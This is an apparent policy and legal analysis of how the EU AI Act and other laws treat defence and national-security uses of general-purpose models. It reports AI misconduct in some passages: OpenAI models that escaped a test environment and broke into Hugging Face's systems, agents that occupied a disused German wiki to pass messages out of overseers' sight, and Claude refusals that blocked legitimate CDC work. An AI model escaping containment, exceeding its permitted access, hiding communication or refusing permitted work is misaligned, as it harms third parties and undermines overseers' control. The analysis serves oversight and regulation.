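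In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Monitoring matters for military use because a provider asked how customers use its model would have to address customers it cannot observe.

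Regnier went further in September, telling reporters that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with particular incidents.

### The public model and its defence version

Suppose Tarnholm used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train its public model. That is six times the threshold for systemic risk, so the heavier duties apply to the public version regardless of what the defence ministry does.

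Whether the duties apply to the defence version depends on who did the extra training, which in the running example was Tarnholm. The European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after the model has gone on sale. On this view the defence version is a later stage of the public model, no matter how much military material went into it, and Tarnholm's duty to keep assessing the model's risks covers both. The ministry's system is still outside the Act. But if military training made the model far better at breaking into networks, Tarnholm would have learned that someone else could train its public model to do the same, and an honest risk assessment would include this risk.

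If the ministry or a contractor does the training instead, the Commission treats it as the provider of the resulting model only if the change is significant. The rough measure is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Tarnholm's model. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

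| Who trains the model further | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of original | Result under the Commission's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnholm | Any amount | Any | Same model, and Tarnholm remains its provider |
| The ministry, on its own computers | 3 × 10^23 | 0.5% | No new provider |
| A contractor that knows the original figure | 5 × 10^24 | 8.3% | No new provider |
| A contractor that cannot find out or estimate the figure | 5 × 10^24 | 8.3% | The contractor passes the test |
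| A contractor that knows the original figure | 2.4 × 10^25 | 40% | The contractor passes the test |

The two contractors that use 5 × 10^24 FLOP do the same work but get different answers because only one of them knows Tarnholm's figure. With a model this large, a modifier has good reason to ask Tarnholm for it.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification passes the compute test and they place the modified model on the market. A contractor that sells the modified model to the ministry places it on the market, at least on the reading that keeps military models in the Act, and must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. A ministry that modifies a model for its own use does not supply it to anyone, so it would not become a provider however much compute it used.

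Few modifiers will get near the compute threshold for becoming providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It is a particularly poor measure for military use. Training a model to stop refusing questions about weapons takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it, yet may matter more for safety than much longer training on military vocabulary.

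The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider can't foresee how a very large modification will change the risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That assumption is reasonable when a bank adapts a model to answer customers' questions, since Tarnholm can guess roughly what the bank will do. It is much less reasonable for a classified programme, where Tarnholm may not know the training data or even the purpose.

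A ministry could also adapt the model through an API, on Tarnholm's servers. The European Commission would then decide case by case who had modified the model, with control over the weights as an important factor. Tarnholm would hold the weights, so it would probably count as the modifier and keep its full duties. If the ministry instead installs the model on its own computers for security reasons, it is less likely that anyone will answer to the AI Office for the changes.

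### The internal version

Tarnholm keeps its strongest model inside the company. Recital 97 exempts purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists internal use that fails either condition as a way of placing a model on the market.

Pistillo, of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to models that companies use only internally. The best argument for companies is that the Act applies to a system as soon as someone puts it into service, which can include the provider's own use, but applies to a model only once it is on the market. A model used only internally seems never to reach the market.

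Pistillo replies that staff rarely use a bare model. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful for writing code or running experiments, and these make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider has built into its own system counts as being on the market once the system is in service. On this argument, the duties begin with internal use, which can start months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its general-purpose models, which are usually the most capable.

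The argument relies heavily on a recital, though, and the same recital contains the exemption for purely internal use. The argument also requires reading "on the market" in a sense far from its ordinary meaning. Pistillo treats the question as open.

Even if internal use is covered, the research exclusions might apply. Pistillo reads the exclusion for scientific research narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which also separates scientific research from product development. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception. A model that helps to build the company's next product would not qualify. Pistillo reads the exclusion for testing and development as ending when the company starts using the model internally.

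Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume otherwise. Andrš connects the question to AI systems that build their own successors, since much of that work would happen inside companies.

If Tarnholm's engineers could not realistically produce the public chatbot without the internal model, the case fits the Commission's example and Chapter V applies. Chapter V could also apply if the internal model is essential to a defence contract, because a ministry is a third party like any other customer and the model would therefore be on the market. However, the tool that the engineers use for that contract may be an excluded system, and Tarnholm would then argue that the model inside it is excluded too.

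### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 did not involve the military, but it raised the question of how far the Act reaches when a model that is not on sale causes harm outside the company that developed it. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing them, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

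In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so the Act's exclusion for testing applies, and the reporting duty covers only models on the market. Küsters regards this as a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by comparison, independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

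Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about this incident in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though they warn that future ones may not be reportable. The conclusions may differ because they concern different models. According to DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released and was available in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. The exclusion for testing covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If the Commission is right that a model remains the same model throughout its life, the Act still applies to later tests on a released model.

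That argument does not apply to the other model. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Under Pistillo's argument, the Act would cover this model if OpenAI's staff were already using it inside a working system. If they had only tested it, the exclusion would probably apply. If GPT-5.6 Sol had not taken part, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even if the damage had been the same.

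The Act might also apply because its exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the attack affected a real company. But that phrase most naturally describes a test that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, rather than an escape. MLex (2026) reports that the point is unclear and that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to change the law.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, so nobody has had to decide whether it was obliged to. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents occupied a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches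 and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It has no obvious deadline for a model that behaves in a way its maker did not intend but does no measurable damage.

### What the AI Office cannot see

Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki. They could find it because it was on the public internet. If a model misbehaved in the same way on a defence ministry's closed network, no outsider would come across it, and its provider might not either.

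Even if Tarnholm learned of a failure, it might not have to report it. The Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction of an *AI system* that leads to certain harms, such as a death or serious damage to property. Suppose the defence version misreads a map during an exercise and soldiers shell a farm, killing the farmer. The malfunctioning system falls outside the Act, so Tarnholm's lawyers could argue that no serious incident has legally occurred. The AI Office could answer that the duty belongs to the model's provider and that the death counts regardless of who was using the system. No official guidance settles the question. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty on systemic-risk models.

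The AI Office's power to evaluate models is similarly limited. It can test the public version, but it needs the ministry's consent to test the ministry's copy. Demanding information does not solve this, because the demands go to the provider, who cannot hand over what the ministry has never disclosed.

Mistral may already be in this position because it has agreed to supply France's armed forces. The AI Office can ask the company which models it has supplied and how it assessed their risks, but France decides whether to disclose how its forces have used them.

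Employees could also alert the AI Office, which has a confidential tool for people who work with providers to report breaches. An engineer at Tarnholm could report that the company had skipped an evaluation of the public model. But reporting a failure in the defence version might disclose a state secret, and a promise of confidentiality from the AI Office would not necessarily be a legal defence.

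A recall would be the hardest case. If the Commission found Tarnholm's model too dangerous to stay on the market, it could order the company to recall the model. The public chatbot would go offline and the police would lose their tool. But the ministry, which runs its own copy and doesn't answer to the Commission on defence, could refuse to give that copy back.

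## Do other laws and treaties leave the same opening?

Most other major AI laws and treaties also leave out defence, national security or both. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, South Korea's AI Basic Act and a bill before Brazil's Congress each have an exclusion. So does M-25-21, the White House memorandum on how US federal agencies may use AI. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, has no general exclusion but defers to the federal government in several provisions.

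Lawmakers can define an exclusion by the type of system, by who is acting or, as the EU did, by purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the August 2026 survey, found that exclusions like the EU's recur across its sample, but it did not count them. It also left out rules on defence and national security, which are often unpublished, so it cannot show what applies in place of the civilian law.

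| Instrument | What it leaves out | Only if the purpose is exclusive? | Defence and national security treated alike? | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems, by purpose | Yes | Yes | Arguably the duties on models |
| Council of Europe convention | Activities, by purpose | No | No: national security is optional, defence is always out | Other international law, including human rights treaties |
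| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems, by purpose, under a decree | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the Act |
| Brazil's bill | Systems, by purpose | Yes | No: defence only | Nothing in the bill |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Systems, by type | No | Yes | Separate rules for security agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Some risks and some contracts, by user | No | Yes | Most of the developer's duties |

### The Council of Europe's two exclusions

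The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty on AI. States that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies' use of AI.

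The Council of Europe's convention (2024) covers national security and defence in separate paragraphs. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but a government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence service. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention altogether. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) traces that wording to the organisation's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of all its work. The defence exclusion therefore reflects the limits of the organisation rather than a judgement about military AI.

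States may exclude national security activities only if those activities still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the Explanatory Report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

States had already accepted these obligations in other treaties, so the condition adds little, but the obligations have some force. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. Human rights law is much less useful for making sure a model is safe, because courts hear complaints about what a state has already done to someone and do not test software before an agency uses it. People are also unlikely to complain about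 a tool they have never heard of.

The exception in Article 3(2) covers activities "related to" national security. Without the word "exclusively", it is on its face much broader than the EU's wording. The Explanatory Report narrows it by stating that the exception applies only "if and insofar" as the activities have that connection, and that dual-use systems stay within the convention for their other purposes. For a model with both civilian and national security uses, the result is close to the EU's. If Tarnholm supplied one system to a hospital and an intelligence service, the convention would still cover the hospital's use.

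On policing, though, the report partly weakens the limits it sets. Ordinary law enforcement stays within the convention, even when it concerns threats to public security, unless national security interests are "at stake". A government that wants to exempt a counter-terrorism unit can claim that such interests are at stake.

States may decline to use the exemption in Article 3(2), which also leaves human rights law in place. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore overstates it by calling it a "blanket exemption". The term fits Article 3(4) better, though the drafters noted that other international law still applies to defence.

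The EU's text leaves room to argue that its duties on models still apply when a system is excluded, but the convention does not. It defines only AI systems, and the Explanatory Report counts building a model and fine-tuning an existing one among the activities in a system's lifecycle. If Tarnholm trained a model further for the defence ministry, that work would be a matter of national defence, just like the ministry's use. Exclusion would also matter less than under the EU's text, because the survey of twenty jurisdictions found that the convention creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

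The convention's exclusion for research is narrower than the EU's in one respect. It exempts systems not yet made available for use, but not tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would arguably cover a test in which a model escaped and read strangers' private data. But the convention binds states, so a company would have a duty only if its government created one.

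In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU join the convention. Joining would not fill the gap in the AI Act, since the convention has much the same gap.

### South Korea's exclusion by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act and a decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 4(2) exempts AI developed and deployed exclusively for national defence or security, and that a presidential decree designates what qualifies.

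In the EU, a company has to work out for itself whether its product falls under the exclusion. An official designation would remove that uncertainty, but South Korea's draft rules gave the power to designate to officials whose own organisations would benefit. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specified which defence and security tasks counted. According to Korean CSOs' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, a joint statement by unions and rights groups, the Commission objected that the draft let the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the national police designate excluded AI in an "arbitrary and overly broad manner".

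The police chief's inclusion matters most for civilians. The Act, in CSET's translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the analysis of faces, fingerprints and similar data for criminal investigations as "high-impact AI", which carries heavier duties. Under the draft, the police chief could designate a face recognition tool as a security tool and exempt it from those duties. The word "exclusively" should prevent this if detectives also use the tool to investigate burglaries, but someone would have to check how the tool is used.

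The Human Rights Commission wanted the government's national AI strategy committee to review each exclusion. The committee is the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" in the official translation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Its review would add a second opinion, but that opinion would hardly be independent.

Once a system is excluded in South Korea, its developer has no separate duties for the underlying model. The Act's safety rules apply to AI *systems* trained with more than a set amount of computing. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of these systems, monitor incidents and send their findings to the ministry. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the August survey, only the EU separates models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere it is often unclear whether a rule covers models or systems, and so which of them an exclusion exempts.

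Many models would fall outside the Korean safety rules anyway, because the draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Tarnholm's public model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is subject to the EU's heaviest duties but would not be subject to the Korean safety rules, with or without a military customer. The Human Rights Commission pointed out that no model in South Korea had reached the threshold and recommended 10^25 instead. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $21,000, and the ministry planned to impose no fines for at least the first year.

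Five days after South Korea's Basic Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate law on defence AI. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reports that the bill would create a legal framework for developing such AI and using it safely and responsibly. The sponsors argued that, because the Basic Act excludes defence, no law systematically regulates the development, operation and safety of military AI. Their argument is unusually direct evidence of a missing rule, since it comes from legislators in both parties who could have defended the exclusion. The armed forces may still have internal rules that the sponsors thought inadequate or did not count.

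### Brazil's bill and the laws that have little to exclude

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to take it up again, along with a government bill to create a national system for regulating AI. Congress had not enacted the Senate's AI bill by 30 July.

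The Senate's text excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence. It does not mention national security, so an intelligence agency would have to argue that its work counted as defence. The journalist Tersandro Vilela reports that the bill would ban systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Armies are the most likely owners of such systems, but the ban would not cover a system developed and used solely for defence. It would then apply mainly to police forces, private security firms, and manufacturers that also sold the systems to these buyers.

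In most countries, the wording of a defence exclusion matters less than how little the civilian law requires. Where there are few binding duties, an exclusion takes little protection away from the public, at least for now. Only 22% of the provisions in the August survey are in binding law. The EU and South Korea are alone in legally requiring AI providers across the whole economy to assess serious risks. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Kenya, Chile and Nigeria have proposed strong duties in bills that had not passed by the end of July. South Africa had nothing within the survey's scope because it withdrew its draft AI policy in April.

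The survey also found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A rule about use can easily exempt an army, because the army's use is separate from everyone else's. A ban on a capability would be harder to confine to civilians when soldiers and civilians use the same model, since the developer would have to remove the capability before release or train a second model without the restriction.

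### Exclusions in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects on the public and keep monitoring it. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and those systems have their own rules.

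A US statute defines a national security system mostly by what it does. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, as well as those critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, do not count as mission-critical, so a Pentagon tool that screens applicants for accounting jobs would normally stay under the civilian guidance. The AI Act is less clear about whether a defence ministry's hiring tool has a "defence purpose".

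The statute also counts any system that must be kept classified at all times as a national security system, whatever its purpose. If the Pentagon ran the same hiring tool on a classified network, the tool would probably fall outside the memorandum. The memorandum binds agencies but not their suppliers, so it does not require anyone to check whether a fault in a military system also affects the public version of its model. The White House can also replace the memorandum without asking Congress, as it did with the previous one after about a year.

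California regulates the developer instead. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. These duties still apply if the developer also sells to the Pentagon. A state can regulate such a company even though it could not regulate the Pentagon itself.

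The law makes three exceptions for federal interests, though. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. To protect national security, developers may redact what they publish. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it both to the public and to an intelligence agency. The company must still assess whether the public could use the model to make a biological weapon, but not what the agency might lawfully do with it. If the agency's version malfunctions in a way the company would otherwise have to report to California, a secrecy clause in its contract with the agency could override that duty. The exception for contracts is narrow, but the company and the agency, which both benefit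 from the contract, may be the only ones who can read it.

New York's RAISE Act is the other main state law on powerful models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's. Like California's law, it places its duties on developers, so selling to a security agency is unlikely to free a company from them. It will probably also treat federal contracts much as California's law does.

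### Two tracks at the United Nations

The UN separates civilian from military AI before discussing any particular model. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain. The Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, adopted in March 2024, had the same limit.

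The UN General Assembly deals with military AI separately from civilian AI. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, an effort led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to such AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. States discuss autonomous weapons in another forum, in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons.

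The split has practical reasons. Diplomats already had disarmament forums for discussing weapons, and governments that would never discuss their arsenals with a scientific panel may accept its advice on medicine or jobs. The panel also has no power to demand information, so a wider mandate would not have given it access to classified files.

The mandate limits which subjects the panel can study more than which models. The panel can examine how well a commercial model finds weaknesses in software, even if an army uses the same model. But if that model gave dangerously wrong answers in both a hospital and a military field headquarters, the mandate would cover reporting only on the answers given in the hospital.

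## Who sets the limits once a model is in military or intelligence use?

Where civilian AI law does not apply, most of the limits come from the government that uses the model. In the United States, the government sets limits through presidential memoranda, Pentagon directives and contracts, and it is also bound by the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war. A president can replace a memorandum at any time, as Donald Trump did in June 2026. A developer can write its own limits into a contract, as Anthropic did, but it usually cannot see whether the customer follows them.

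### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It applied mainly to government rather than to companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI policy documents. The White House published a framework with it that sorted AI by how agencies used it. The framework prohibited some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum safeguards for agencies, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

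Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or take humans out of the loop in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. High-impact uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and identifying a person in real time by biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, and it had to keep trained people in charge.

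Senior officials could waive the framework's safeguards, and some of its prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Nobody outside the government could enforce either.

Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. Much of the memorandum is about speed. It directs agencies to get the most advanced commercial models to their staff "without delay" and from several suppliers. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and commanders and agency heads are accountable for breaches.

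NSM-25's safeguards depended on how a system was used, whereas most of NSPM-11's depend on whether the system works and stays under its operators' control. A tool that reliably identified faces in a crowd could meet every technical standard in NSPM-11, regardless of why the agency wanted to identify people. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little protection because it covers only what the law already prohibits.

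The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to give soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI while ensuring responsible use. Supporters of the change could argue that officers already answer for breaking the law, so a separate list of forbidden uses mainly adds paperwork. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that agencies now have little guidance on how to comply with the law. It also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. EPIC campaigns for tighter rules, but its main factual point is easy to confirm, because NSPM-11 neither lists high-impact uses nor sets minimum safeguards for them.

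### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Requiring the Pentagon's permission for changes to a military model addresses a serious weakness, which is that a supplier might otherwise be able to switch off an army's software during a battle, even if it never did so. But the requirement can also delay repairs. A developer that finds a safety flaw in its model can fix the public version the same day, but it can only warn the Pentagon and wait for permission to fix the military version.

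As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers.

The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this clause as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The clause is slightly narrower, because it concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use, and a promise in a contract doesn't give the company the technical means to do that. However, the Pentagon had already called Anthropic's contract terms an "operational veto", so it would probably apply the clause to such terms as well.

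### The documents due in September 2026

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September 2026, for three documents that matter here:

- an updated directive on autonomous weapons
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems
- a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues"

It is unclear which of these the government has issued. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, and a classified annex is secret by definition.

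The governance policy is the most important of the three for general-purpose models because it could restore some of the requirements the government removed with the old framework. Its drafters are supposed to keep it as consistent as they can with M-25-21, the memorandum for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". If they took that seriously, security agencies would again have to test high-impact AI before using it and assess its effects on people. The public might not find out if the policy left these requirements out.

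The old framework lapsed on the day Trump signed NSPM-11. Until the new policy arrived, agencies had to rely on general law and whatever internal rules they had kept. A second set of documents, including standard methods for testing AI, was due in early October and may also be partly classified.

### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive permits such weapons, but they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must normally approve each weapon before development and again before fielding.

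NSPM-11 orders an update, followed by annual reviews. Crowell & Moring thought in June that the update could radically change American policy. A month later, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and said a basic problem is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command to use these weapons, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before Vincent (2026) reported on new guidance for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

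The directive would not cover many military uses of a general-purpose model, even if everyone agreed on the definition. If a model reads intelligence reports and suggests targets, and an officer approves each one, the model isn't a weapon and the officer has made the choice. The rules for autonomous weapons therefore don't require a senior official to approve the model's use. Yet an officer with hundreds of suggestions to review may approve nearly all of them.

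### What binds European forces

European armies must follow the laws of war whatever software they use. These laws require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions before attacking. Every EU member state has also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of that protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

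A weapons review suits a missile better than a language model. Each state decides for itself whether software counts as a means of warfare, and states rarely publish the results. The defence version of Tarnholm's model needs no review if the ministry uses it to draft letters, but probably needs one if the ministry later connects it to a targeting system. Further training after that review could change the behaviour that the lawyers had approved.

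NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, among them lawfulness, reliability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch a system off. They are commitments rather than law, and NATO has no inspectors to enforce them. Some states have gone further. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024 that makes named people responsible for a system's risks. The French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partly autonomous ones. Mistral, for example, supplies the French forces, so the limits on their use of its models depend on France's own rules and whatever terms the company has negotiated in its contract.

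### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best test of what limits a contract can set. The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

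US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

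Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what Pentagon users typed, and it could not change or shut down a model once it had delivered it. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or from a business partner.

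Developers can limit how a model is used by training it to refuse certain requests, which works even on networks they can't reach. But these refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to give the agency suitable access.

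The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained each limit in emails to the Pentagon. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

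On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs. Lin observed that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

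Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations and four rulings

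On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One is section 3252 of the US military code, which lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its national security systems, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mayer Brown (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

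| Date (2026) | Court | Designation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Section 3252 | Blocked for the time being, along with Trump's order to agencies |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Stayed in force while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court, California | Section 3252 | Struck down |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Upheld, by two votes to one |

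The April ruling did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. When they ruled, the United States had been fighting Iran for more than a month. MeriTalk reported that the two spring rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

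Government lawyers had by then retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update, they told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using Claude as a general tool to write software for the Pentagon.

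In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, not a company that argues openly over contract terms.

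The Pentagon's evidence was thin. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was then negotiating with Anthropic. The department's own rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary instead. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Two days after writing the memo, Michael told Anthropic in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here".

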